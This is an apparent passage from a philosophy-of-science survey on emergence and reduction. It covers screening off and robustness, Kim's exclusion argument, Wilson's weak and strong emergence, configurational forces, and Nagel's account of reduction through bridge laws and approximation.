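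If a2 instead goes to B with probability 0.6, screening off fails, because the probability of going to B now depends on whether the system is in a1 (0.2) or a2 (0.6). A also no longer has a fixed probability of going to B. The probability is 0.4 if a1 and a2 are equally common, and 0.24 if nine in ten systems in A are in a1.

The chance can even depend on how long the systems have been in A. Suppose 500 systems start in a1 and 500 in a2, and any that don't go to B stay in the same microstate. In the first step 100 leave from a1 and 300 from a2, which is 40 per cent of the total. In the next step 80 of the remaining 400 leave from a1 and 120 of the remaining 200 from a2, which is a third of the 600 still in A. To an observer who could see only A and B, a system's chance of going to B would seem to depend on its past, although the probabilities for each microstate are fixed.

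The condition comes from Woodward's *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) and from Robertson, who applied it to laws and dynamics as well as causes. Both also require that the microscopic details be relevant before we know the macrostate. In the first version of the example, suppose b1 and b2 each stay in B with probability 0.9, and the system is equally likely to be in A or B. The chance that it will be in B at the next step is then 0.55. Learning that it is in b1 raises the chance to 0.9, so the microstate is relevant. But if we already know that the system is in B, the chance is already 0.9, and learning that it is in b1 doesn't change it.

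Without such a requirement, robustness would be too easy to find. Newton's theory of gravity applies equally to red and blue masses, so one might call gravity robust under changes of colour. Woodward replies that no underlying theory gives any reason to expect colour to make a difference, so there is nothing for the higher-level theory to screen off.

Woodward states the condition in terms of interventions instead of observed probabilities. The difference matters if a2 almost never occurs. The system would then go from A to B in about 20 per cent of recorded cases, and knowing the microstate would hardly ever improve a prediction. But if an experimenter put the system into a2, it would go to B three times as often. The behaviour of A is therefore robust under the changes that usually happen, but not under all possible changes.

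### Viruses, trout and turkeys

In *Emerging into the rainforest*, Franklin and Robertson (2024) call an entity emergent if it takes part in dependencies that are novel and that screen off lower-level details. A dependency can be a law, a causal relation or a rule for how a system changes over time. It is novel if it differs in type from the dependencies among the parts. For example, the Boltzmann equation for a gas works in only one direction of time, while the equations for the gas's colliding molecules work equally well in both.

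They require screening off only approximately. A minute fraction of a gas's microstates would make it gather in a corner of its container instead of spreading out, and we can either exclude these explicitly or accept a tiny error. Total cholesterol fails even the approximate condition as a predictor of heart disease, because it matters whether the cholesterol is high-density or low-density. The two kinds are like a1 and a2 in the version with unequal probabilities.

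Franklin and Robertson want to defend scientific realists, who believe in the entities of well-confirmed theories, against the idea that whatever we can reduce is not really there. Their main example is the tobacco mosaic virus, a rod 300 nanometres long in which 2,130 identical protein units surround a helical strand of RNA. Biologists may well be able to explain everything the virus does from its molecules, but to predict whether a tobacco leaf will become mottled, we only need to know whether an active virus has infected it. Once we know that, most of the molecular detail is irrelevant to the prediction. The dependence of mottling on infection is also novel, since none of the proteins can mottle a leaf alone. If researchers found that the virus had subtypes that mottled leaves in different ways, Franklin and Robertson would count the subtypes as emergent and not the virus as a whole.

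Trout and turkeys are emergent for similar reasons. A "trout-turkey", a standard example in metaphysics, is an object composed of one particular trout and one particular turkey, wherever they are. Franklin and Robertson argue that it fails the screening-off condition, because to find out where it will be tomorrow, we have to track the trout and the turkey separately and combine the results. They say the centre of mass of all philosophers of science fails for the same reason. Franklin and Robertson take no stance on whether trout-turkeys exist in some other sense, and claim only that scientific realists have no reason to believe in them.

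This argument works if we describe the trout-turkey by a total or an average. If its combined weight is eight kilograms, the trout could weigh one kilogram and the turkey seven, or the trout three and the turkey five, and the animals' future weights would differ in the two cases. But we can choose a better macrostate, that both animals are healthy, and use it to predict whether both will be alive tomorrow. If they live far apart, the chance of this is the trout's chance of surviving multiplied by the turkey's. Each animal's health screens off its own molecules, so the two animals' health together screens off the molecules of both, and the trout-turkey does as well on this test as the trout.

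Franklin and Robertson give the example of two stars that orbit each other and together circle a black hole. We can predict the pair's path from its centre of mass without following either star, so this is a case of screening off. Franklin and Robertson still don't count the pair as an additional entity, because it obeys the same law of gravity as each star. The example suggests that novelty has to exclude the trout-turkey, which likewise obeys no law beyond those of trout and turkeys. But this works only if we compare the trout-turkey with the two animals, because compared with molecules, the survival of two animals is as novel as the survival of one.

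The definition also needs a small repair, because the rule for the pair combines the rules for the trout and the turkey and so is not identical to either. One could add that a dependency is not novel if it merely joins separate statements about the parts. This would exclude the trout-turkey but not the gas, because the temperature of a gas does not determine the speed of any one molecule.

With that repair, the account gives a good reason to treat viruses differently from arbitrary combinations. It is less likely to persuade someone who believes only in fundamental physics, because Franklin and Robertson assume from the start that there are genuine higher-level laws and causes. They also assume that there is some answer to the objection that microscopic causes make higher-level causes redundant.

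### Novelty and robustness come apart

The pair of stars shows that behaviour can be robust without being novel. The mass of a gas is another example, since it is just the sum of the molecules' masses and hardly changes however fast they move.

The glider's motion, by contrast, is novel but not robust, because removing any one of its five living cells destroys the glider. The results below show what happens when each cell is removed from the pattern at step 0 in the earlier table.

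| Cell removed | What becomes of the other four |
|---|---|
| (1,2) | A ring of six cells that never changes |
| (2,3) | Four separate rows of three that blink for ever |
| (3,1) | A square of four cells that never changes |
| (3,2) | All cells are dead after two steps |
| (3,3) | All cells are dead after three steps |

Yet the glider satisfies the screening-off condition fairly well. If we know that a glider is heading down and to the right, we can predict its path without knowing which of its four arrangements it has, unless, as Franklin and Robertson note, it runs into debris. Screening off compares only microstates in the same macrostate, and a glider with a missing cell is no longer a glider. How much the details matter while a system is in a macrostate is therefore separate from how easily a disturbance removes it from that state. A gas in a bottle is robust in both respects, but a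 glider is robust only in the first.

### How much variation is enough?

Butterfield sets no minimum for the variation that robust behaviour must survive, and screening off doesn't supply one. If every macrostate contained just one microstate, screening off would hold trivially, since the macrostate would already include all the microscopic detail. Woodward makes the same point about a theory that reproduces every distinction made by the theory below it. Such a theory needs no further information from the lower-level theory, but this is not an interesting kind of independence.

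Any threshold for robustness would be arbitrary, and several philosophers prefer to speak of degrees. For Robertson, a fact is more autonomous the more lower-level facts it is independent of. Woodward (2001) discusses Sandra Mitchell's similar proposal to replace the sharp division between laws and accidents in biology with a scale that includes stability. Sendall (2026), in *From Grounding to Stabilisation*, ranks competing models by the range of transformations under which their central relations still hold.

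How robust a behaviour is also depends on exactly which behaviour we test. Experimenters rewired ferrets' brains so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The animals could see, but performed differently from normal ferrets on some fine visual tasks. The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Thomas Polger took this difference as evidence that the two kinds of brain don't realise the same property. Woodward answers that two systems can be alike in some effects and not in others, just as water and oil obey the same equations of flow with different viscosities. Ferret vision is robust under the rewiring for the tasks on which both groups do equally well, and less robust for the others.

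Grading robustness works well when one behaviour survives every change that another survives, and others too, but many pairs of behaviours are not like that. Lead has no electrical resistance below about 7.2 degrees above absolute zero, and we can warm a colder piece slightly without any resistance appearing. The pressure of a gas in a closed bottle changes with any warming. But we can replace every molecule of the gas with one of another kind and keep nearly the same pressure, whereas lead's lack of resistance would not survive replacing every atom with copper, which does not superconduct at any temperature anyone has tested. Neither behaviour is simply more robust than the other. We could rank them only by deciding whether changes of temperature or changes of material matter more, which depends on what we want to explain.

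## Must emergent properties have causal powers of their own?

Franklin and Robertson assume that a virus can cause a leaf to mottle, although one could object that the virus's molecules are already enough to cause this. For many metaphysicians, this objection is the central problem of emergence. They think that a higher-level property adds something to the world only if it makes a causal difference, so they define novelty in terms of causal powers. Carruth (2018), in *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers*, gives several reasons for this definition. If a whole can do something that we can't attribute to its parts, there must be something besides the parts that does it. The definition also makes the debate partly empirical, since scientists can look for causes, and it gives emergentists and reductionists a common subject to debate.

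A causal power is what a thing can bring about, in suitable circumstances, because it has a certain property. A magnet attracts a pin because it is magnetic, and falls to the floor because it has mass. The example comes from *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson 2024), the philosopher Jessica Wilson's summary of her 2021 book. Wilson means "power" to be neutral between theories of causation, so even someone who thinks causation is just regular succession can agree that magnets have the power to attract pins.

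### The exclusion argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually take physicalism, the view that the physical determines everything else, to imply the causal closure of the physical. Under this principle, every physical effect has a purely physical cause that is sufficient to bring it about or, if chance is involved, to fix its probability. If we trace the movement of an arm back through muscles and nerves, we should therefore never reach a point where a non-physical cause is needed. Closure doesn't rule out non-physical causes, however.

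From 1989, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that closure leaves distinct higher-level properties with nothing to cause. Suppose a woman has a headache, which depends on a state of her brain, and she reaches for an aspirin. Wilson sets out Kim's argument as six premises that can't all be true, and each premise has opponents.

| Premise | In the example | Who denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The headache depends on the neural state, which guarantees it at least by a law of nature | Substance dualists, who think the mind is a separate substance |
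| Reality | The headache and the neural state both exist | Eliminativists, who think there are no such things as headaches |
| Efficacy | The headache causes the arm to move | Epiphenomenalists, who think pains are by-products without effects |
| Distinctness | The headache is not the neural state | Reductive physicalists, including Kim |
| Causal closure | The arm's movement has a sufficient physical cause | Strong emergentists |
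| No overdetermination | The movement doesn't have two separate sufficient causes | Weak emergentists |

Efficacy implies that the headache moves the arm. Closure implies that the movement also has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the neural state. The headache and the neural state are both real and are distinct, so the movement has two sufficient causes. This can happen, as when two people's rocks hit a window at the same moment, but such cases are rare coincidences. It is hard to believe that one occurs every time a headache leads somebody to take an aspirin.

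The argument also applies to mental effects. Suppose the headache causes a worry, which has its own neural basis. The neural state underlying the headache causes the one underlying the worry, and this second state guarantees the worry. The first state is therefore enough to produce the worry, and the headache again seems redundant.

The argument also applies outside the mind. We could replace the headache with a tornado that tears off a roof, and the neural state with the motion of the air molecules. Kim concluded that we should reject distinctness and identify higher-level features with physical ones. Multiple realisability makes this harder, because headaches in different people or species may have different neural bases. Some philosophers therefore identify each particular headache with a particular neural event, but deny that headaches in general are one neural type. The arm's movement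 then has only one cause, although we can still ask whether that event moved the arm because it was painful.

The philosopher Erica Onnis suspects that Kim's argument depends on "Alexander's dictum", the principle that to be real is to have causal powers. Wilson (2024) replies in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence* that Kim can assume much less. Even if numbers exist without causing anything, the argument still applies to pains as long as pains have effects. Ordinary experience and the laws of psychology suggest that they do. This seems right, so epiphenomenalists have to explain away a good deal of evidence.

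### Having fewer powers than the base

Wilson argues that only two of the replies in the table leave room for emergence, because only these keep higher-level features real, dependent, distinct and causally effective. She draws a definition of emergence from each. In both definitions, the emergent feature belongs to something made entirely of physical matter, and its physical base guarantees it, at least as a matter of natural law. The base is a feature of the whole arrangement of particles rather than of any single particle.

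- In Weak emergence, a particular instance of the higher-level feature has some, but not all, of the powers that its base has on that occasion.
- In Strong emergence, it has at least one power that its base lacks.

Nothing can be both Weakly and Strongly emergent in relation to the same base, although the names suggest that Strong emergence includes Weak emergence. If all of a feature's powers belong to its base, as Weak emergence requires, the feature cannot also have a power that the base lacks, as Strong emergence requires. Bedau's "weak emergence", which requires a simulation, is a different notion.

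Suppose the woman's neural state can make her reach for an aspirin, make her wince, and produce a particular signal in an electrode at one spot in her brain. Her headache can do the first two but not the third, because she could have had the same headache with slightly different neurons firing and no signal at that spot. The headache therefore has fewer powers than the neural state, so the two are distinct. The difference also explains why we mention the headache when we explain her behaviour, since she would still have reached for the aspirin if slightly different neurons had produced the headache.

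Weak emergentists accept that the movement has two sufficient causes, but deny that these causes are like the two rocks. The headache and the neural state share a single power, which acts once. Wilson compares this with a plane and its wheels, which both touch the runway when the plane lands.

To argue that a feature really has fewer powers, Wilson often counts degrees of freedom, the independent quantities needed to specify a system's state. For example, a steel ball may have 10²³ atoms, and locating each one takes three numbers. If we treat the ball as rigid, six numbers give its position and orientation. Such a description lacks information needed to apply the laws governing the atoms, and Wilson concludes that the feature it describes is not identical with any lower-level feature. A sceptic can reply that we have merely left out details about the atoms. Wilson doesn't claim to refute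 this reply, but thinks the sceptic must justify not taking the appearance of higher-level things at face value.

In a symposium on Wilson's book in the journal Argumenta, the metaphysician Karen Bennett argued that this solution assumes more than it seems to. It works only if the headache and the neural state have literally the same power, so we must be able to count powers as individual things. Wilson replies that talk of powers is only shorthand for what a feature contributes to an effect, and that the contributions of the two causes overlap. But the solution depends on there being one shared contribution rather than two that are exactly alike, and this neutral reading makes it harder to see why there is only one.

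Bennett prefers a test for overdetermination that doesn't appeal to causal powers. Two causes overdetermine an effect only if each would have produced it without the other. The rocks meet this condition, because each would have broken the window alone. But if physicalism is true, the neural state can't occur without the headache. It therefore couldn't have produced the movement alone, so the movement isn't overdetermined.

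Wilson objects that two people could agree that each will throw a rock at a window only if the other does. Their throws overdetermine its breaking, but if one of them hadn't thrown, neither would have, and the window would be intact. This doesn't seem to refute Bennett's test, which asks what would happen if one person threw and the other didn't. The agreement makes that unlikely, but the window would still break. Wilson's other objection is better. Some Strong emergentists think the laws linking brains and pains could not have been different. On their view, too, the neural state can't occur without the headache, so the test fails to separate them from physicalists.

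McLaughlin (2024), in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, raises a related difficulty for Weak emergence. Wilson's definition allows the law that links a neural state to a pain to be fundamental. If it were, physicalism would be false even if pains had no new powers, because the world would contain a basic law about pain. McLaughlin proposes amending the definition to require that the law hold because of physical laws and conditions. Wilson agrees that there may well be a case for such an amendment.

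McLaughlin also wants an explanation of how a headache can cause something that would have happened in exactly the same way without it. Bennett's test suggests answering that the neural state could not have occurred without the headache. But this answer requires a stronger connection between the two than a law of nature that might have been different, so it isn't available on Wilson's original definition.

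### New powers and new forces

A Strongly emergent headache would contribute something to the arm's movement that the neural state does not, so the movement would have no sufficient physical cause. One objection is that Strong emergence "collapses" because the supposedly new power may have belonged to the neural state all along. The neural state guarantees the headache, which has the power, so the neural state can produce the same effect by way of the headache.

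Wilson's preferred reply is that powers depend on fundamental interactions, as a magnet's power to attract pins depends on electromagnetism and not on gravity. The headache has the power and the neural state lacks it if we consider only the physical interactions, but the neural state has it too if we include every interaction. Whether the power is new depends on what we compare it with, as in the definitions of novelty that don't mention causation.

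The answer also depends on how we count powers. As Carruth explains, some philosophers think a rubber band has a single power to stretch, which it can show by stretching two centimetres or three. Others think each power has only one kind of effect. Suppose particles behaved unusually inside a brain. Someone who holds the first view could say the particles had always had the power to do this but had never before been in the right arrangement. On the second view, the same behaviour would be evidence for a new power. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker called powers that particles show only in certain arrangements "micro-latent", and thought emergence involves them.

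Physics offers a more concrete idea. Suppose three particles A, B and C exert forces only in pairs. The total force on A is then the force from B plus the force from C, and we can measure each in an experiment with two particles. But there could also be a force on A that is zero unless all three particles are present and suitably arranged. No experiment with two particles would reveal it. McLaughlin (1992) called such forces "configurational" and found the idea in some of the British emergentists' work. These forces would explain why Broad thought nobody could deduce how silver chloride behaves from how silver and chlorine behave elsewhere.

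A configurational force must also be fundamental. Nuclear physicists use forces that act among three protons or neutrons at once, but these arise because protons and neutrons have internal structure, so they are not the kind Broad needed.

Configurational forces are consistent with the general equations of mechanics. Newton's second law gives a body's acceleration from the total force on it, whatever produces that force, and Schrödinger's equation likewise takes a system's energies as input. McLaughlin still thinks that the idea of configurational forces is coherent, that only evidence can decide whether they exist, and that there is no evidence for them.

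His historical argument concerned chemistry. A special force that appeared only in compounds was a reasonable guess until quantum mechanics explained the chemical bond without one. The usual calculation for a hydrogen molecule includes only the electrical attractions and repulsions between pairs of particles. With small corrections from relativity and quantum electrodynamics, such calculations now give the energy needed to pull the molecule apart to within one part in a million of the measured value. Any configurational force in that molecule would have to be extremely weak.

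In the symposium, McLaughlin added an argument from quantum field theory, drawing on the physicist Sean Carroll. In this theory, fields interact only at the same point in space and time. Physicists could add new particles or forces to it, but not a force that depends directly on the arrangement of a whole region. The theory has been very successful under conditions on Earth, including those inside human brains. McLaughlin thinks this success outweighs any impression we may have that a fundamental force of will moves our bodies.

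The last point is aimed at Wilson, who thinks that Strong emergence may well occur. She argues that we experience ourselves as choosing freely, that nobody has given a good enough reason to distrust this experience, and that such free choice would be Strongly emergent. In the first of her four replies to McLaughlin, she says she doesn't regard interaction at points as essential to quantum field theory. Physicists have to average a field over a small region to get a well-defined quantity, and they have studied versions of the theory with nonlocal interactions since the 1940s.

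This reply makes it harder to say that the theory strictly rules out configurational forces. But physicists mostly introduced nonlocal interactions to remove infinities at extremely short distances, whereas a force of will would presumably have to depend on the arrangement of particles across centimetres of brain. The theory may allow nonlocal interactions at very small scales, but that is not evidence for such a force.

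Wilson also mentions the weak nuclear interaction as a precedent. Physicists introduced it because the decay of certain nuclei, which are complex, seemed to violate conservation laws. This shows that physicists are willing to add a fundamental interaction when they have evidence for one. But it is a poor precedent for a force that needs a complex arrangement, because the weak interaction also makes a single muon decay, and a muon has no parts in the standard theory.

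### The shape of molecules

Chemistry may contain something that quantum mechanics doesn't explain. The philosopher Robin Hendry thinks that the structure of molecules may be Strongly emergent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his argument relies particularly on isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. Hendry disagrees with the physicist Paul Dirac, who wrote in 1929 that the laws underlying all of chemistry were completely known and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too hard to solve.

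Ethanol and dimethyl ether both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but ethanol boils at 78 degrees Celsius and dimethyl ether at about −25 degrees. Schrödinger's equation for the nine nuclei and twenty-six electrons is the same for both. Chemists usually assume a structure by fixing the nuclei in a chosen arrangement, and then calculate what the electrons do. Hendry concludes that the particles and their interactions may not determine a molecule's structure, and that the structure may in turn affect how the particles behave.

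Eric Scerri, another philosopher of chemistry, thinks neither McLaughlin nor Hendry has made a convincing case. He suggests, against Hendry, that a molecule's interaction with its surroundings may help to fix its structure. If so, we shouldn't expect to find the structure in the equation for an isolated molecule. The details depend on a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the encyclopedia treats the question as unresolved.

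The existence of isomers alone is weak evidence for strong emergence. One equation can describe many different states, just as one law of gravity allows a planet many different orbits. Even Broad included the arrangement of the parts in his description of the whole. Hendry's stronger point concerns the symmetry that Anderson discussed. The stationary states of an isolated molecule may lack the definite shape that chemists attribute to it. But this is a problem about how quantum mechanics gives rise to definite shapes in general, and nobody has measured a force in ethanol that electrical theory doesn't account for. McLaughlin's argument against configurational forces in chemistry therefore still holds, although it doesn't prove that quantum mechanics fully explains molecular structure.

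Yates (2016) argues in *Demystifying emergence* that molecular shape can have new powers without any new force. A water molecule is bent, with its two oxygen-hydrogen bonds at an angle of about 104.5 degrees. The oxygen side has a slight negative charge and the hydrogen side a slight positive one, so the molecule tends to line up in an electric field. If the three atoms lay in a straight line, the effects of the two bonds would cancel. The positions of the atoms completely fix the molecule's shape, and Yates accepts that we can deduce the shape from basic physics. But he argues that the molecule has the power to line up because of its shape, not because of the particular physical properties that give it this shape.

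Wilson answers that we may need to mention the shape in an explanation even if it has no power that its base lacks. The formula for the dipole moment, which measures this separation of charge, supports her answer. We multiply each particle's charge by its position and add up the results, and the positions already determine the shape. The power is therefore new only if the base leaves out the particles' spatial relations and lists just their charges and masses.

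### Downward causation and Butterfield's definition

Downward or top-down causation occurs when a higher-level feature affects things at a lower level, as when a headache moves the atoms in an arm. On Weak emergence this doesn't conflict with closure, because the neural state has the same power. A conflict arises only when the whole makes a physical difference that the parts and their laws don't determine. Scientists who study complex systems often write about top-down causation, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, it is frequently unclear which kind they mean. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry's example was a wheel rolling downhill, which carries its molecules along. We can predict a molecule's path from the motion of the wheel. But gravity and the forces from neighbouring molecules also account for that path, so the example doesn't show that anything else acts on the molecule.

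Butterfield rejects top-down causation, and his account of emergence doesn't require it. He defines emergence in terms of novelty, robustness and a comparison class, without mentioning causes. In his main examples, one can deduce the novel behaviour from the bottom theory T_b. The laws of T_b then already cover what the parts do, so an additional influence from the whole would explain nothing more.

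This neutrality is useful because it lets the definition apply to a circle as the limit of a sequence of polygons, where nothing causes anything, and to infinite magnets, which don't exist and so have no effects. People can also agree that a behaviour is emergent while disagreeing about Kim's argument. A reductive physicalist can say that a bar's magnetism is identical with an arrangement of its atoms and still find it novel and robust compared with single atoms. McLaughlin remarks that emergence as solid-state physicists understand it is certainly not Strong emergence, and he would have liked Wilson's book to discuss whether it is Weak. We don't need to answer that question to apply Butterfield's definition to solids.

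The disadvantage is that the definition ignores differences that many philosophers care about most. Suppose that pains move our arms in one theory, and that in another they are by-products that never affect anything. If pain is equally novel and robust in both theories, Butterfield's definition counts it as emergent in both. The definition would also count both ordinary magnetism and the effects of a configurational force as emergent, although discovering such a force would overturn much of physics. It leaves out little that anyone disputes about an iron bar, since all sides agree that the bar picks up nails, but it leaves open whether the woman's headache helped cause her to reach for the aspirin.

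## What does it take for one theory to reduce to another?

Broad called a property emergent only if nobody could deduce it from the parts, whereas in Butterfield's main examples of emergence, we can deduce it. To compare the two positions, we need to know what it takes to deduce one theory from another. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the standard account from 1949 onwards, chiefly in *The Structure of Science* (1961).

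For Nagel, T_t reduces to T_b if the laws of T_t follow logically from the laws of T_b. (Physicists say instead that T_b reduces to T_t.) But T_t usually has terms that T_b lacks. The mechanics of molecules has no term for temperature, for example, so we can't deduce a law about temperature from mechanics alone. We also need bridge laws, which link the terms of the two theories.

The ideal gas law is a simple case. The earlier formula for the pressure p of an idealised gas in a volume V implies that pV is two-thirds of the total kinetic energy, because each mv² is twice a molecule's kinetic energy. Mechanics alone doesn't relate this energy to temperature. But if we add the bridge law that the average kinetic energy of a molecule is 3/2 kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, we get the ideal gas law, pV = NkT, for N molecules.

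According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Nagel thought a bridge law could state a connection of meaning, a convention or an empirical fact. Much of the later criticism concerns which of these a bridge law should state.

### Definitions and proofs

Butterfield takes the exact form of Nagel's idea from logic. He treats a theory as a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from them, and assumes that T_t and T_b share no vocabulary except logical words such as "and" and "every". T_t is then a definitional extension of T_b if we can add to T_b a set D of definitions, one for each term of T_t, so that every theorem of T_t becomes provable. The definition of a property P has the form

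for all x, P(x) if and only if φ(x),

where φ is an expression in the language of T_b, however complicated. The definition of a relation has the same form with more variables. A definition in this sense only has to ensure that P and φ apply to the same things.

We can try this out on the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let T_b be the theory of addition, and let T_t be a small theory of "less than" with three laws: no number is less than itself; if x < y and y < u, then x < u; and of any two different numbers, one is less than the other. The set D needs only one definition:

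x < y if and only if x + z = y for some z other than 0.

We can now prove all three laws. The first holds because if x were less than itself, x + z would equal x for some z other than 0, which is impossible. The second holds because if x + z = y and y + w = u, then x + (z + w) = u, and z + w isn't 0 because z isn't. The third holds because, given two different natural numbers, we can add something to one of them to get the other. The theory of "less than" therefore reduces to the theory of addition. If we had left out "other than 0", we would have defined "less than or equal to" instead, and the first law would have failed.

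The result also depends on T_b. If we include the negative numbers, 5 + (−2) = 3, so the definition makes 5 less than 3. No other definition in terms of addition alone would work either, because replacing every number with its negative keeps all the facts about addition the same but reverses the order. If T_b also includes multiplication, we can define "less than" again by saying that x < y if and only if y is x plus four squares that are not all 0. This works because squares are never negative and, as Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770, every natural number is a sum of four squares.

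Butterfield sets no limit on the length of a definition or a proof, so either could run to a million pages, although he thinks that many in physics are remarkably short. T_t may also seem to describe objects that T_b doesn't. Sometimes these turn out to be objects that T_b already describes, as when James Clerk Maxwell identified light with electromagnetic waves. In other cases we can construct them from T_b's objects, usually with set theory.

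### Statistical mechanics and the ergodic hypothesis

Butterfield's main physical example here is the equilibrium statistical mechanics of an isolated system, such as N molecules in a sealed and perfectly insulated box. Describing the molecules exactly takes 6N numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum. These numbers define a point in a space of 6N dimensions. The point moves as the molecules move, but it stays on a surface of equal energy because the total energy is constant.

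To predict a quantity such as pressure, physicists average it over this surface, weighting each region by the microcanonical measure. To find a region's weight, we let the energy vary by a tiny amount, so that the surface becomes a thin layer, and work out how much of the layer's volume lies over that region. Energy and volume are already part of mechanics, so we can define the measure in mechanical terms, provided the logic is strong enough for calculus. Butterfield concludes that this form of statistical mechanics is a definitional extension of the mechanics of the molecules.

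The averaging needs a justification, however, because the gas is in only one state at a time. A common one is the ergodic hypothesis, which says roughly that the system eventually comes as close as we like to every state on the surface. If we count this hypothesis as part of statistical mechanics, the theory no longer reduces to mechanics, because mechanics doesn't imply the hypothesis. Mechanics allows a gas whose molecules never affect one another. Each molecule then keeps its speed forever as it bounces off the walls, so the gas never gets near a state in which one molecule has most of the energy.

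More definitions would not help, because we can already state the ergodic hypothesis in mechanical terms, and defining new terms never lets us prove anything new in the old ones. We have to strengthen T_b with an assumption about the particular system. For example, Yakov Sinai proved in 1970 that two hard discs with zero total momentum are ergodic if they collide on a surface whose opposite edges are joined. Whether statistical mechanics reduces to mechanics therefore depends on what we include in each.

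Sticker (2026) thinks, in *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation*, that gaps like this one are typical. When Ludwig Boltzmann derived the growth of entropy, he assumed that the velocities of two molecules are statistically independent before they collide. This assumption can't be derived from mechanics alone. As Josef Loschmidt objected in 1876, for every motion in which entropy rises, mechanics also allows the reverse motion, in which it falls. Sticker argues that such assumptions belong to neither theory and that we need a third, a "bridge theory", to contain them.

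Boltzmann's assumption is a claim about molecules, not a definition, so Butterfield can treat it like the ergodic hypothesis and add it to T_b. It seems to matter little whether we count the assumption as part of T_b or as a separate theory, as long as we state it. Sticker's example of chemical bonds raises a different problem. Chemists have four methods of identifying the bonds in a molecule, which sometimes give different results for the same quantum state, and Schrödinger's equation gives no reason to prefer any of them. But reduction requires only that some set of definitions makes the theorems of T_t provable, so T_b doesn't have to determine which definitions to use.

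### Is deduction too weak?

Many philosophers think that reduction takes more than deduction. *Scientific Reduction* lists some odd consequences of the purely logical account. Every theory would reduce to itself, and also to any inconsistent theory, because anything follows from a contradiction. Two theories could also reduce to each other. For example, we can define "greater than" by "less than" and vice versa, but neither is more basic.

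Nagel had already added informal conditions. The premises should be well established and not invented to make the deduction work, and T_b should help scientists improve T_t. Butterfield reports that Nagel also required the defining expression φ to play a role in T_b, so it can't be an arbitrary list of unrelated cases.

Kim thought these conditions don't address the main problem, which is that bridge laws may themselves need explaining. Suppose we add to neuroscience the law that a creature is in pain if and only if certain neurons are firing. We might then be able to deduce that pain makes people reach for aspirin, but we still wouldn't know why that firing goes with pain rather than with an itch or with nothing. Kim called such bridge laws "brute unexplained primitives". The philosopher Robert Causey required bridge laws to state that two properties are identical, not just that they apply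 to the same things. In a stock example, even if all creatures with hearts also have kidneys, having a heart is not the same property as having kidneys.

If any true "if and only if" statement can serve as a bridge law, even Broad's model example of an irreducible property, the behaviour of silver chloride, becomes reducible. We can add a bridge law that links the properties of silver chloride to the right combination of silver and chlorine, and then "deduce" how silver chloride behaves without having learnt anything new about it. When Broad denied that this behaviour could be deduced, he meant deduced without such a bridge law.

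*Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) proposes deducing bridge laws so that they are not brute. We first define a term of T_t by a role. For example, we might define light as whatever travels from lamps to eyes, bends in glass and casts shadows. We then show from T_b that electromagnetic waves of certain wavelengths do all this. It follows that light consists of those waves, so we need not guess this bridge law or adopt it as a convention. Kim's account of reduction also begins by defining the higher-level property by its role.

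This answers Kim's objection wherever a role captures everything we mean by a term, as it plausibly does for light in physics. Pain is a harder case, because many philosophers think that no description of its causes and effects includes how it feels. If they are right, the link between the feeling and the neurons remains unexplained, even if we can deduce everything that people in pain do.

Butterfield considers the dispute partly verbal. If reduction requires more than deduction, fewer cases count as reductions, and some of the added conditions rule out novelty. In his weaker sense, a theory can reduce to another and still describe something novel. He grants that philosophers should still ask whether a given deduction explains anything. The silver chloride case supports this, because the deduction is valid but explains very little.

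### Is deduction too strong?

In the 1950s and 1960s, other critics made the opposite complaint, that even the standard examples of reduction fail Nagel's test. According to Galileo's law, a body falling near the Earth has constant acceleration, but in Newton's theory of gravity its acceleration increases slightly as it approaches the Earth's centre. The two contradict each other, so we can't deduce Galileo's law from Newton's theory, although almost everyone would say that the law reduces to the theory.

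The contradiction is very small. If g is the acceleration at the surface and R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres, Newton's theory gives an acceleration of

g / (1 + h/R)²

at height h, which for small heights is nearly g(1 − 2h/R). Over a fall of 100 metres, the acceleration therefore changes by about 3 parts in 100,000. In a vacuum the fall takes about 4.5 seconds, and the body lands roughly 0.06 milliseconds later than Galileo's law predicts from the value of g at the surface. At a height of 400 kilometres, where the International Space Station orbits, the acceleration is more than 11 per cent lower, and nobody should use Galileo's law.

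Nagel replied that deducing a close approximation to T_t is enough. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner developed this idea in 1967. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, he required that a corrected theory, T_t*, be deduced from T_b and any bridge laws. The corrected theory has to be strongly analogous to T_t, predict more accurately in almost all cases, and show why T_t was wrong yet worked so well. Newton's formula for the acceleration at height h meets these conditions. Galileo's law is wrong because it leaves out height, but it works well for falls from buildings and towers because they are tiny compared with the Earth.

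John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim had suggested in 1956 that we give up the deduction. They required only that T_b explain every observation that T_t explains, and do so more systematically. But on this view, the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston would reduce to the modern theory of combustion, even though the modern theory replaced it. We also couldn't use such a reduction to work out when we can keep using Galileo's law, as we can with Newton's formula.

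Critics of Nagel and Schaffner complain that neither says in general how close an approximation must be. Butterfield thinks we don't need a general rule, because in each case we can calculate the error and judge it. This seems right for falling bodies, but it is less helpful where a theory is wrong about what exists, since no number measures how far phlogiston is from oxygen. The philosophers Clifford Hooker, Paul Churchland and John Bickle accept a scale that runs from smooth reductions to outright replacements. In every case that involves correction, however, only T_t* is strictly a definitional extension of T_b. The older theory is close to something we can deduce, but it is still false if T_b is true.

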